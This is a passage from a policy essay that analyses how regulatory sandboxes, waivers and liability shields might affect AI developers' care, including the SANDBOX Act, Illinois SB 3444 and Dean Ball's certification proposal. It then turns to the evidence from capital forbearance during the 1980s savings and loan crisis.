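It is uncertain how much looting contributed to the crisis. *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993) attributes only about 10% of the cost of dealing with failed thrifts to fraud. That counts against looting as the main explanation, although the figure would exclude any legal looting.

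Looting applies less readily to AI than gambling does. A looter needs someone who keeps lending on bad terms, and Akerlof and Romer point out that private lenders would learn to stop. Government insurance kept money flowing to thrifts, but AI developers have nothing quite like it. The closest equivalent to those lenders is the people a test injures, who become creditors without agreeing to lend. Owners could sell their shares or pay themselves before those people's claims arrived, but a waiver would not supply the cash for them to take.

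### Racing, expectations and loyal officials

Even a rich AI developer may have a reason to cut safeguards, because it is racing competitors. The safeguard in the earlier example costs $1 million and reduces expected harm by $3 million. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes would normally buy it even if no rule required it.

Suppose two such developers are competing for a market worth $20 million to whichever releases first, and skipping the safeguard raises a developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. That higher chance is worth $4 million, and skipping also saves the $1 million cost of the safeguard, but it adds $3 million in expected payments to victims. Each developer therefore gains $2 million by skipping, whatever the other does. If both skip, their odds are even again, and each ends up $2 million worse off than if both had bought the safeguard.

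Requiring both developers to use the safeguard solves this problem, and waiving the requirement for both brings it back. This objection to waivers is more serious than the one from the simple liability model, where a waiver does not affect a firm that pays for all the harm. The objection depends on how much winning is worth, because both developers would keep the safeguard even under a waiver if the market were worth less than $10 million.

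*Sandbox or Quicksand* (Woodall, 2026) describes a different incentive to rush. Woodall wrote it for Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that includes consumer, labour and civil rights groups. It covers the financial AI sandbox in the CLARITY Act and a similar House bill. The sandbox would waive rules only for AI projects, so a bank could escape a rule by handing the work to an AI system. Woodall calls this "a kind of subsidy" for AI and says that firms would keep the benefits while the public carried the risks. He also objects that regulators would have to approve any application "more likely than not" to meet the bill's loose criteria, and that the bill requires no continuing tests of whether a system still works as intended.

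Relief may also change what firms expect in future. Sharma's *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* notes that when governments rescue banks, other banks may come to expect help and take more risk. Waivers could similarly lead AI developers to expect more relief. A developer has much less reason to design its product to comply with a waived rule if it expects the waiver to be renewed or the rule to be repealed than if it expects the rule to return in two years.

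Officials who approve a test may become invested in its success. The purpose clause of the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) mentions AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, but not safety or better rules. An official who has promoted a pilot on those grounds and then sees early signs of harm faces much the same choice as in Kane's model. The official can stop the pilot and admit a mistake now, or let it continue with some chance that nobody will notice.

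### How a waiver could weaken a lawsuit

A waiver can weaken a lawsuit even if, as under Senator Cruz's bill, consumers keep the right to sue. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) reports that Cruz told a hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass".

To prove negligence, a victim normally has to show what a reasonable company would have done and that the defendant did less. If the defendant broke a safety rule meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of accident, courts often count the breach as evidence or proof of negligence. A company with a waiver had permission to depart from the rule, so the victim may be unable to rely on a breach and may have to prove what a reasonable company would have done, often with expert witnesses.

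This matters most where fault is already hard to prove. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026) argue in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* that suing a company over bad AI legal advice often costs too much to be worthwhile because AI systems are so opaque.

In the safeguard example, a developer that skips the safeguard causes $5 million of expected harm, while one that buys it for $1 million owes nothing under negligence. The developer buys it if skipping it would mean expecting to pay at least $1 million in damages, a fifth of the harm. Suppose the developer has plenty of money, and victims would recover their losses 60% of the time if they could point to a broken rule but only 15% of the time if they couldn't. With the rule in force, the developer would expect to pay $3 million in damages for skipping the safeguard, so the threat of lawsuits alone would be enough to make it buy. A waiver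 would remove the rule and reduce the expected damages to $750,000, which is too little to make the developer buy.

The argument applies only to rules that set a safety standard. Waiving a filing requirement would do little to weaken a victim's case. Applying for a waiver might even help the victim, since the SANDBOX Act would make the company list the foreseeable risks in writing, and a lawyer could use that list to show that the company knew of the danger.

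### What critics say about the two bills

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said the SANDBOX Act would give companies "hall passes" from rules that protect the public and treat Americans as "test subjects". His organisation also said the bill favoured "corporate immunity". That claim goes too far because the bill keeps civil liability, but the negligence argument gives it some basis.

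Tech Oversight's *Ted Cruz AI Moratorium Reboot, Whistleblowers Testify About Meta Cover-Up* warns of favouritism. If the White House decides who gets a waiver, companies close to the administration could escape rules that still bind smaller competitors. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025) objects that the Act places "corporate deregulatory goals over the public interest". The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* includes the Act among bills that it says would block states from enforcing their own AI laws, but this objection is weaker because the Act's waivers cover only federal rules.

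Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, supports sandboxes and thinks they should help agencies learn to write better rules. He faults this bill for concentrating power in the White House, allowing broad and lengthy waivers without a clear rationale, and having no way to turn what companies learn into wider reform.

Illinois's SB 3444 would have gone further by removing victims' claims altogether in most large disasters. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which backed the bill at the time. The word "all" was also an exaggeration, since the shield did not cover smaller harms.

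SB 3444 would have made victims prove intent or recklessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous. She thought intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped legislators in two other states draft bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would give so little in return for near-total protection. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

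The shield would have put even a rich developer in a similar position to the lender with assets of 95 in the lending example. The developer could have kept the profits from a risky release, and other people would have borne the loss if the result was bad enough.

### Are AI developers like the insolvent lender?

Without such a shield, the comparison depends on what the developer has to lose. The AI legal start-ups that Amir and colleagues describe resemble the insolvent lender fairly closely. A small company can serve thousands of users at low cost, and a single systematic error could cause far more harm than its assets would cover. But a start-up with little cash is not necessarily insolvent. Its founders may hold shares they expect to be worth a lot, and a serious accident could wipe out that value. Such founders may have more in common with the owners of the lender with 110, who turned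 the gamble down.

If developers do have a lot to lose, critics of a waiver need to show that the waived rule was what kept those developers careful. In the lending example, the capital requirement of 8 clearly kept lenders careful, because it kept out every lender that would have wanted the gamble. The rules that companies want waived for AI are more varied. A requirement to fit a steering wheel does little for passengers in a car that drives itself, but guidance on checking a bank's models may be the main reason anyone at the bank looks for errors.

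## The case that well-made relief leaves care intact or improves it

Supporters of relief give two reasons why it need not make developers careless. Some think it removes little protection, because the waived rules suit older technology and most other law still applies. Others would use it as an incentive, offering it only to developers that accept outside oversight.

### Old rules and the laws that remain

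Senator Cruz has said that people who create or use AI in a sandbox "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". Fraud, for example, would remain a crime during a waiver. Loesel (2025), in *Putting Our AI Regulations to the Test*, quotes Cruz's remark with approval and adds that developers now work under rules meant for "static software". Loesel also writes that a company immediately loses its protection if it fails to report harm. The company would immediately lose its protection from enforcement, but not the waiver itself, because OSTP must first allow 30 days to fix a breach.

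Loesel compares a sandbox to a clinical trial that tests a rule instead of a drug. If companies do no harm without the rule, Congress can consider dropping it. But drug trials usually assign patients to treatment at random and follow a comparison group. Companies in a sandbox would choose whether to seek a waiver and from which rule, and they would report their own accidents. Good results from these volunteers would be weak evidence that other companies could do without the rule.

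He also answers the charge that the bill serves big technology companies. Those companies can already afford the lawyers they need to comply, he writes, so start-ups would gain most. This is plausible, but it strengthens the worry about care. Start-ups are often the firms least able to pay for an accident, so a waived rule is more likely to have been keeping them careful.

Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* gives an example of an outdated rule. A device that reads heart images could improve each time it receives data from more patients, yet its maker may need FDA approval for even minor changes. A waiver would let the FDA relax this requirement for one product without rewriting it for the whole industry. Here the rule may reduce safety, because patients get the worse version while the better one awaits approval.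 But an update can also make a device worse, so the waiver would help only if someone still tested each update. Cruz's bill also would not allow the FDA to waive approval requirements set by statute.

Utah gave relief to ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Its chief executive, quoted by Reason Foundation, said the agreement let the company explore new products "without fear of regulatory risk". Supporters can take this as evidence that legal fear was holding back a useful product, though critics can reply that the same fear may have kept the company careful.

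Fear of lawsuits can also keep a product off the market even when it is safer than what it would replace. Suppose missed diagnoses from heart scans cause $10 million of harm a year, and an AI system would cut this to $4 million. The developer expects to earn only $3 million, because hospitals bear little of the cost of missed diagnoses and won't pay much to avoid them. If the developer had to pay for the remaining $4 million of harm, it would lose $1 million, so it would stay out of the market.

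Now suppose the law makes the developer pay for only half the harm. It might take less care and let the harm rise to $5 million, but it would pay $2.5 million and still make a profit. Patients would suffer half as much harm as they did without the system. The argument supports limits on liability more than it supports sandboxes, since a waiver that preserves lawsuits would not bring this system to market. It also depends on the new system replacing something more dangerous. An AI model that helps people do harm they could not do before has no such benefit to offset its risks.

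The White House has also objected to some kinds of liability. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, asks Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could cause excessive litigation. The phrase appears in the chapter on protecting children, so it is narrower than it sounds. The framework later goes further, recommending that states not be allowed to "penalize" developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. In *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, think this could lead to a liability shield like those that protect US gun makers and social media platforms. But the White House does not explain whether "penalize" includes damages in a private lawsuit, and it would let states keep enforcing their general laws on fraud and consumer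 protection.

In a statement quoted by PPC Land, OpenAI also gave safety as a reason for initially backing Illinois's SB 3444. That reason holds only if the conditions attached to the bill's liability shield would have produced more care than the shield removed, and the bill required little in return.

### An exchange of immunity for oversight

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a more demanding exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It would work as follows:

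1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private organisations that oversee AI developers. Each organisation must have technical and legal credibility and be independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one of these organisations, which publishes safety and security standards, certifies developers that meet them, and audits each one every year.
3. Victims can no longer bring tort claims against a certified developer for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
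4. A developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
5. The private organisation can also withdraw protection from a developer that stops meeting its standards.
6. The commission periodically audits each private organisation and decides whether to renew its licence.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of an organisation that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

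Ball limits the protection to misuse because he sees AI as a platform, like electricity or the telephone network. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. If AI comes to underlie most human activity, he argues, courts could treat almost any misuse of it as foreseeable. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone harmed by a business's use of Manus would find Anthropic the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. Judges and juries without expertise would then set the industry's first safety standards.

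The comparison with a phone company is weaker for prevention, because an AI developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests and can monitor how people use it. Ball accepts that developers are often best placed to act. He writes that if criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds a day, the police would struggle to respond to each one. His proposal therefore relies on the certifier's standards to produce the care that lawsuits would otherwise encourage. If those standards left out a useful safeguard, a fully shielded developer would have little reason to adopt it.

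Ball also offers weaker versions, in which protection could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above it, the developer would have either no protection or only the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. SB 3444 did the opposite and shielded developers only from the largest disasters. Ball's weaker versions keep liability for the worst harm, although developers are least likely to be able to pay for harm on that scale.

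Another version would replace the full protection with the same presumption for all claims, which would preserve some of the incentive to take care. In the safeguard example, the break-even share under negligence is one fifth. The threat of lawsuits would still lead the developer to buy the safeguard if the presumption cut victims' chance of recovering their losses from 60% to 30%, but not if it cut that chance to 10%. Ball thinks some developers would probably refuse to join for this weaker protection.

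A developer's interest in joining also depends on how much it could lose in court. Suppose courts would hold a developer liable for $5 million a year in expected harm from misuse, and certification costs $2 million a year. A developer that could pay for all the harm saves $3 million a year by joining. A developer that could pay for only 20% of it expects to pay $1 million, so joining would leave it $1 million worse off. The exchange is therefore least attractive to the developers with the weakest reason to take care. This matters less for the leading companies Ball has in mind than for start-ups.

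The proposal's most obvious weakness is that a certifier could sell immunity to developers that meet only lenient standards. Private certifiers would compete for developers' business, and a developer that wanted protection at the lowest cost would look for the weakest standards. Unlike an insurer, a certifier would not have to pay when a client caused harm.

Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer it certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax.

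This works only if revocation is a serious threat. Suppose a lax certifier saves a developer $1 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $10 million. The developer gains by choosing the lax certifier as long as the yearly chance of revocation is below 10%. The real chance could easily be lower. Revoking the licence of a certifier that several leading companies used would expose them all to lawsuits at once, which would give members of the commission a reason to delay, like the officials in Kane's model of bank regulation. Revocation might also cost the developer little if it removed protection only for future harm and the developer could quickly join another certifier. Ball does not specify whether victims of earlier misuse could sue after a revocation.

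Illinois's experience raises a different doubt, about whether governments need to offer immunity in exchange for oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which requires annual audits but gives developers no liability shield in return. A supporter of Ball's scheme could answer that developers readily accept mandatory audits only when the audits require little of them, and that a certifier able to offer immunity could demand more. The strength of that answer depends on how demanding the Illinois audits turn out to be.

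### Why testing works better with liability

Ball's scheme replaces some liability with checking. Guerreiro and colleagues used the December 2023 version of their model to study what can be lost in such a replacement. In that version, the developer chooses how novel to make the system, whereas in the 2026 version the system is already designed. The choice of novelty is the closest either version comes to letting the developer choose how much care to take. A more novel system is worth more to its users, but its effects on everyone else are harder to predict.

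In this version, a test on a tiny group of users reveals exactly how harmful a system is. The developer can charge users everything the system is worth to them, but suffers only as much harm as any other individual. If N other people are harmed, the most harm per person that society should accept is 1/(N + 1) of the most the developer would accept. With 99 other people, the developer would release a system up to 100 times as harmful as society should allow.

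Requiring a test and the regulator's approval prevents these releases, but it doesn't make the developer choose a safer design. Suppose the developer can build either of two systems. The figures below are in millions of dollars and leave out development costs and the developer's small share of the harm.

| Design | Worth to users | Harm to others | Net gain to society | Developer's profit without liability | Developer's profit with liability |
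|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Novel | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40 |

The regulator would approve either system because each does more good than harm. Without liability, the developer builds the novel system, which earns it $20 million more than the familiar one but leaves society $40 million worse off. With liability, it builds the familiar one.

Liability alone would be enough in this version if the developer could always pay for the harm it caused. But suppose it never has to pay more than it earned from sales. A system worth $100 million to users is equally likely to cause no harm or $250 million of harm, so releasing it untested costs society a net $25 million on average. The developer keeps $100 million if the system is harmless and nothing if it isn't, so it expects to gain $50 million and releases the system untested. The insolvent lender in the earlier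 example made the same kind of bet.

A mandatory test stops the developer from making this bet. The test involves so few people that it does almost no harm. If it reveals that full release would cause $250 million of harm, the developer would have to hand over all its revenue if it went ahead, so it withdraws the system without an order from the regulator. The limit on its liability now matters only for systems it would withdraw anyway, so it no longer has a reason to choose too risky a design. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that mandatory testing combined with limited liability gives the best outcome whenever a system is risky enough to be worth testing. For safer systems the test causes needless delay, but this does little harm if the test is short.

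If a government keeps the test but drops liability, the developer chooses a design that is too novel and then releases some systems that do more harm than good. A regulator with the power to block releases can prevent those harmful releases but can't correct the choice of design.

The 2026 version seems more favourable to dropping liability. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are too optimistic, so liability alone fails even if developers can pay for all the harm they cause. The limited trial and the regulator's decision work without liability, but only because the system is already built and liability can no longer affect its design. The model also judges outcomes by society's estimate of the risk, which the regulator shares, so a regulator with a poor estimate would do worse.

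Both versions suggest that dropping liability is less dangerous once a system exists and a regulator can stop its release. A permanent shield is riskier because developers know about it when they decide what to build. SB 3444 would have been such a shield, and it gave no regulator the power to block a release. Under Ball's scheme, the certifier would have to use its standards to influence what developers build, as well as to check the finished models. The SANDBOX Act keeps liability but doesn't require a small trial before a wide release, so a company that could pay for little of the harm could still risk releasing an untested system widely.

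A test may also miss the harm that matters most. If a harm strikes one user in 100,000, a trial on 1,000 people has about a 99% chance of missing it. The 2026 version allows some uncertainty to remain after testing, but its regulator still has to decide based on the trial's results. Liability can give a developer a reason to guard against rare harms that a trial misses, but only to the extent that the developer could pay for them.

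### What divides the two sides

Supporters of liability shields doubt that lawsuits make firms much more careful, so they dispute critics' prediction that shielded firms will cut precautions. Ball points out that very few tort cases reach trial and that courts award widely different sums for similar harms. If lawsuits are too erratic to guide firms, accident rates should barely change when a shield takes effect.

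The sides also disagree about whether relief yields information. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator sees whatever the trial reveals. Real companies report on themselves and may have reasons to leave things out, so some regulators forgive firms for problems the firms report themselves. Supporters need examples of regulators who learned something from a test and used it to improve a rule or stop a product.

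Relief may also not end on time. In the model, the regulator withdraws a harmful system as soon as the evidence justifies it, but the officials Kane described had careers to protect and let insolvent lenders stay open. Extending a trial can make sense when the results are unclear, but repeated extensions give the company and the officials who approved the trial more reason to keep it going.

Finally, the sides differ over how much developers have to lose. Cruz's assurance that the same laws still apply is persuasive when a developer has a lot of money and a reputation at stake, because a serious accident would badly damage the company even with the rule waived. But the threat of lawsuits gives a developer much less reason to be careful if it could cause far more harm than it could pay for.

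## What happened when savings and loans were excused from capital rules

Dealing with the failed savings and loans (thrifts) of the 1980s cost about $160 billion. Most economists who have measured the effect of letting insolvent thrifts stay open think it increased the losses, though their estimates differ widely and one study found that it saved money. The damage from capital relief alone is harder to measure because Congress gave thrifts new powers and more deposit insurance at about the same time, and the regulator had too few examiners to watch them.

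### How rising interest rates made thrifts insolvent

Thrifts took deposits that savers could soon withdraw and lent the money to home buyers for many years at fixed rates. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, committed to reducing inflation, and interest rates rose sharply. Three-month Treasury bills paid 16.3% in May 1981, according to DeGennaro and Thomson. Thrifts had to pay savers more to keep their deposits, while their old mortgages still earned the old rates. *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991) reports that 85% of the roughly 3,750 insured thrifts lost money in 1981.

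Higher rates also reduced the value of the mortgages. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at commercial banks, gives an example in its history, *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. A $100,000 loan that pays 8% might sell for $80,000 once new loans pay much more, but the thrift still owes its depositors $100,000. The thrift is $20,000 short even if the borrower never misses a payment. Thrifts' books did not show these losses because they recorded loans at their original value.

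The savings and loan industry's tangible capital, which excludes goodwill and similar assets, fell from 5.3% of its assets in 1980 to 0.5% in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 savings and loans with combined assets of $220 billion were insolvent on this measure.

### How the regulator relaxed the rules

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated thrifts and ran their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC). Many officials thought thrifts' losses existed only on paper, so they wanted to keep the thrifts open until interest rates fell.

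The board first cut the capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980, then to 3% in January 1982. Two older provisions reduced the effective requirement further. A thrift could calculate the 3% on its average deposits over five years, so a fast-growing thrift needed capital of less than 3% of its current deposits. A new thrift had 20 years to reach the full requirement. Under these rules, owners could start a thrift with $2 million and grow it to $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year, with capital equal to about 0.15% of assets.

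The board then changed the accounting rules so that thrifts could report more capital than they had:

- From September 1981, a thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss could spread the loss over ten years. It could count the part it had not yet recorded as an asset.
- From the same month, a troubled thrift could issue certificates to FSLIC and count them as capital. FSLIC usually paid for them with promissory notes instead of cash.
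- From July 1982, a thrift that took over another could write off the resulting goodwill over as long as 40 years.
- From late 1982, a thrift could count a rise in the value of its own buildings as capital, although it did not have to record the fall in the value of its mortgages.

The goodwill rule had the largest effect. If a healthy thrift took over the one in the FDIC's example, with its $80,000 loan and $100,000 of deposits, it would record the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill. Goodwill normally represents something of value, such as loyal customers, but here it represented only the shortfall.

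The buyer could even report a profit on the deal. As the loan approached repayment, its recorded value rose from $80,000 back to $100,000, which added $2,000 a year to income over ten years. Under the old rule, the buyer also wrote off $2,000 of goodwill a year, which cancelled the gain. Under the new rule, it wrote off only $500 a year and reported an annual profit of $1,500 that came entirely from the accounting. Thrifts' goodwill rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up two thirds of the capital they reported to the board.

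Congress wrote the relief into law with the Garn-St Germain Act of 1982. A 1980 law had let the board set the capital requirement anywhere between 3% and 6%. The 1982 Act removed that range and required only "adequate reserves in a form satisfactory" to the insurer.

The same two laws allowed thrifts to take new risks. The 1980 law expanded their power to lend to property developers and raised the limit on deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. The 1982 law removed the cap on loans relative to the property's value, so a thrift could lend a developer the whole appraised value of a project.

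The lenient accounting also limited the board's enforcement powers, because it could act only on the basis of the capital that thrifts reported under its rules. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts with $360 billion in assets had negative tangible capital, but only 71, with $14.8 billion in assets, were insolvent under the board's rules.

### Why the insurer could not close them

At the end of 1982, FSLIC had $6.3 billion in reserves and was itself insolvent by either of two estimates of thrift losses. A national commission later estimated that closing the 415 insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, assuming that each one's debts exceeded its tangible assets by 10%. Kane, who used market values and counted thrifts that still looked solvent on paper, put 1982 losses above $100 billion.

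FSLIC was also short of staff. It had 34 employees in 1980, while the FDIC had more than 3,500, including 460 who specialised in winding up failed banks. These figures come from Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*

The board could not realistically have closed every insolvent thrift in 1982, because only Congress could have supplied the missing money and the Reagan administration opposed spending any. But the board could have stopped them from growing, which would have cost the insurer nothing. The industry's assets instead grew by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as those of banks. Empire Savings and Loan in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, and failed in March 1984. The board then limited growth, and the industry's growth rate fell from nearly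 20% in 1984 to less than 10% in 1985.

Interest rates fell after 1982, as officials had hoped, and many traditional thrifts became profitable again. But thrifts with negative tangible capital still held 35% of the industry's assets in 1983, and many thrifts were moving into commercial property. In 1986 oil prices collapsed, and property values in Texas and other oil-producing states fell with them.

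By then the board's chairman, Edwin Gray, wanted to end the relief. He told Congress in late 1985 that FSLIC needed another $14–15 billion. Congress waited nearly two years and provided $10.8 billion, when estimates of the problem had reached $50 billion. They rose to $200 billion by 1989. Romer and Weingast argue that Congress was the main source of forbearance between 1985 and 1987, and that its behaviour was ordinary. Members helped thrifts in their districts deal with the regulator, as they did for other local businesses, and the taxpayers who would bear the cost had not organised to object.

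In 1989 Congress finally paid for a clean-up. It abolished the board and FSLIC and created the Resolution Trust Corporation to close or sell failed thrifts.

### What the delay cost

Government auditors put the final cost of the crisis at $160.1 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid about $132 billion. The $160.1 billion total is not the cost of forbearance, because prompt closure would have been expensive too. Subtracting the commission's $25 billion, which leaves about $135 billion, doesn't give the cost of forbearance either. The two sums are years apart and need adjusting for interest, and the final bill includes thrifts that were solvent in 1982 or did not yet exist. Regulators chartered nearly 500 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986.

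Isolating the cost of waiting requires comparing an estimate of what closing a group of weak thrifts early would have cost with what the same thrifts cost later. DeGennaro and Thomson started with the 996 thrifts that failed to meet their capital requirement at the end of 1979, about a quarter of all FSLIC-insured thrifts. They set aside 44 that closed or merged in 1980 and estimated the market value of the assets and debts of the other 952. All but 55 were insolvent at market value. Closing them in 1980 would have cost about $8.4 billion, including legal and administrative costs.

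By July 1992 the government had closed 361 of these thrifts directly, at a cost of $49.7 billion. Most of that spending came late in the decade, so DeGennaro and Thomson converted it to its value in 1980, using the interest rates on government debt. It came to $20.3 billion, which makes the cost of waiting about $12 billion. Their highest estimate for prompt closure was $14.7 billion, and on that figure waiting cost about $5.6 billion. (The paper prints $6.7 billion, but its own numbers do not support this.)

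These estimates leave out some large costs. Another 103 of the 952 thrifts merged into thrifts outside the sample, which later failed at a cost of $12.1 billion in 1980 values. DeGennaro and Thomson counted none of this because they could not tell how much of it came from the thrifts in their sample. They also left out losses at thrifts still open in 1992 and any harm to the wider economy.

Philip Bartholomew of the Congressional Budget Office produced a much larger estimate in 1991. According to DeGennaro and Thomson, he studied 1,130 thrifts that the government had closed or rescued since 1980 or expected to close or rescue in 1991. He estimated what each would have cost if regulators had acted as soon as its tangible capital ran out, and found that prompt action would have saved up to $66 billion in 1990 dollars, about half of what these thrifts cost.

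His sample contains only thrifts that failed, however, which can exaggerate the cost of waiting. Suppose 100 insolvent thrifts would each cost $10 million to close today. If the regulator waits, 60 of them will fail at a cost of $20 million each, and 40 will recover at no cost. A study of the 60 failures would find that waiting doubled their cost from $600 million to $1.2 billion. But a regulator who acted promptly would not know which thrifts would recover. Closing all 100 would cost $1 billion, so waiting added $200 million. If more than half of the thrifts recovered, waiting would save money.

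Kane and Yu avoided this problem by estimating the market value of every FSLIC-insured thrift from 1985 to 1989, including those that later recovered. They then estimated what closing or selling all the insolvent ones would have cost in each year. The table uses their assumption that disposing of a thrift costs 15% of its assets, plus the amount by which its debts exceed its assets.

| End of year | Thrifts insolvent at market value | Combined shortfall ($ billion) | Cost of closing or selling them all ($ billion) |
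|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,073 | 31.8 | 118.2 |
| 1986 | 1,194 | 45.5 | 150.2 |
| 1987 | 868 | 45.8 | 117.1 |
| 1988 | 705 | 50.7 | 126.4 |
| 1989 | 676 | 43.1 | 116.9 |

Kane and Yu also included a cost that the other studies omit. An insolvent thrift stays open only because the government backs it, so in their view taxpayers were supplying its capital without receiving a shareholder's return. They charged 20% a year for that capital, which came to $40.4 billion by 1989. Including that charge and the $5.4 billion the government spent on failed thrifts in 1989, settling everything that year would have cost $162.7 billion. If disposal cost 9% of assets, their figures add up to $133.2 billion, although they report $119.6 billion in the text.

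The cost of waiting in these years depends heavily on the 20% charge. Without it, the bill for the remaining insolvent thrifts was about the same in 1989 as in 1985, but the government had spent another $43.4 billion on failures in between. The 1989 bill plus that spending comes to $160.3 billion, which is close to the final cost of the crisis only by coincidence. If the government could borrow at 8% a year, the 1985 bill of $118.2 billion would have grown to $160.8 billion by 1989, so waiting would roughly have broken even. This fits the view of Lawrence White, a former thrift policymaker, that by 1986 it was too late for FSLIC to cut its losses by much. Kane and Yu disagree, arguing that taxpayers were carrying a shareholder's risk and should have earned more than a lender's return.

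### The evidence that waiting worked

Benston and Carhill came to the opposite conclusion in 1992. They found that many troubled thrifts avoided excessive risk. According to Kane and Yu, who used the same data source, Benston and Carhill judged forbearance to have been a profitable strategy for taxpayers between 1985 and 1989.

Some of Kane and Yu's results support this. They calculated how much would have been saved or lost if the regulator had delayed all closures for one year. A delay starting in 1986 would have saved $15.7 billion, and one starting in 1988 would have saved $29 billion, but delays starting in 1985 and 1987 would have lost $9.8 billion and $12.1 billion. These figures include the 20% charge but exclude thrifts that became insolvent during the year of delay, whose shortfalls ranged from $4.2 billion to $23.5 billion. If the delay caused most of those new insolvencies, by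 letting insolvent thrifts undercut sound ones, it lost money overall. If they would have happened anyway, short delays saved money about half the time.

Many insolvent thrifts recovered. Patricia Rudolph followed 237 that were insolvent under standard accounting rules at the end of 1982. By the end of 1987, 68 were solvent again, 77 were still open but insolvent, 69 had merged, and 23 had closed or needed FSLIC's help to stay open. Some of the 68 recovered by raising money from investors, which a strict regulator would have demanded at the start.

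Some thrifts recovered but still had little capital. A similar study by the US General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government, found that 65 of 222 insolvent thrifts had regained solvency by September 1986, but only 25 of those 65 had capital above 3% of assets. The owners of the other 40 still had little to lose if their thrifts became insolvent again.

Only 29% of the thrifts Rudolph followed became solvent again during those five years, even though falling interest rates were helping thrifts.

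The disagreement is partly about who received the gains. Thrifts that recovered in 1987 together had $8.3 billion of capital by the end of that year, which belonged to their owners. If the government had taken shares in exchange for forbearance, it could have used those gains to offset its losses elsewhere.

### Whether the relief caused the risk-taking

The cost estimates do not show whether relief changed how thrifts behaved. Even a careful thrift could have lost more money by staying open, because property prices fell. Three later studies compare thrifts or states that differed in how leniently the government treated them.

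Hundtofte compared states, measuring forbearance in each as the share of banking industry assets held by institutions that had capital below 3% and were still open between 1984 and 1988. States with more forbearance might have differed in other ways, for example if regulators were more patient where the local economy was weak. So he looked for what economists call instruments, which here are influences on forbearance that had no other obvious connection to a state's economy in the 1980s.

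One instrument was whether the state had long offered a charter for savings banks, which did much the same business as savings and loans. These banks spread through only some states in the 19th century. The FDIC supervised the state-chartered ones and had the money to close them, so states that had them tended to see less forbearance. The other was the amount of forbearance in the rest of the state's regulatory district, because some district offices closed failing thrifts more slowly than others.

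In states with one standard deviation more forbearance than average, lenders held about 15 percentage points more of their assets in high-risk loans, mainly for commercial property and construction. House prices and the number of empty buildings both rose faster while the forbearance lasted. After 1989, these states' economies grew about one percentage point a year more slowly, and they lost more than 3% of output in total.

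Hundtofte found that among lenders with capital below 3%, those with more capital made more high-risk loans. Under the simplest account of moral hazard, they would have made fewer, because their owners had more to lose. Lenders in high-forbearance states also held more high-risk loans than lenders with similar capital elsewhere. He suggests that competition spread the risk-taking, as careful lenders loosened their terms to keep customers. FDIC examiners likewise recalled borrowers in the 1980s getting banks and thrifts to bid against each other. If he is right, forbearance can make even firms that never receive it less careful.

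However, his method cannot fully separate the effects of forbearance from those of weak supervision. The FDIC closed failing savings banks faster than FSLIC closed thrifts, but it also supervised them more closely. A district office that was slow to close thrifts may also have been slow to examine them.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) describes a case where only the level of supervisory attention changed. In September 1983 the board's regional office for Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants, which left two field agents to supervise nearly 500 thrifts. The office moved to be near a major airport, not because of anything the thrifts had done.

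Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in this district with those elsewhere, because the same capital rules and investment limits applied to all of them. Before the move, the share of assets in risky property investments followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, the thrifts that had lost their supervisors increased that share by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than the others. This was a large change for thrifts that started with about 7.5% of their assets in such investments and had very little capital to absorb losses.

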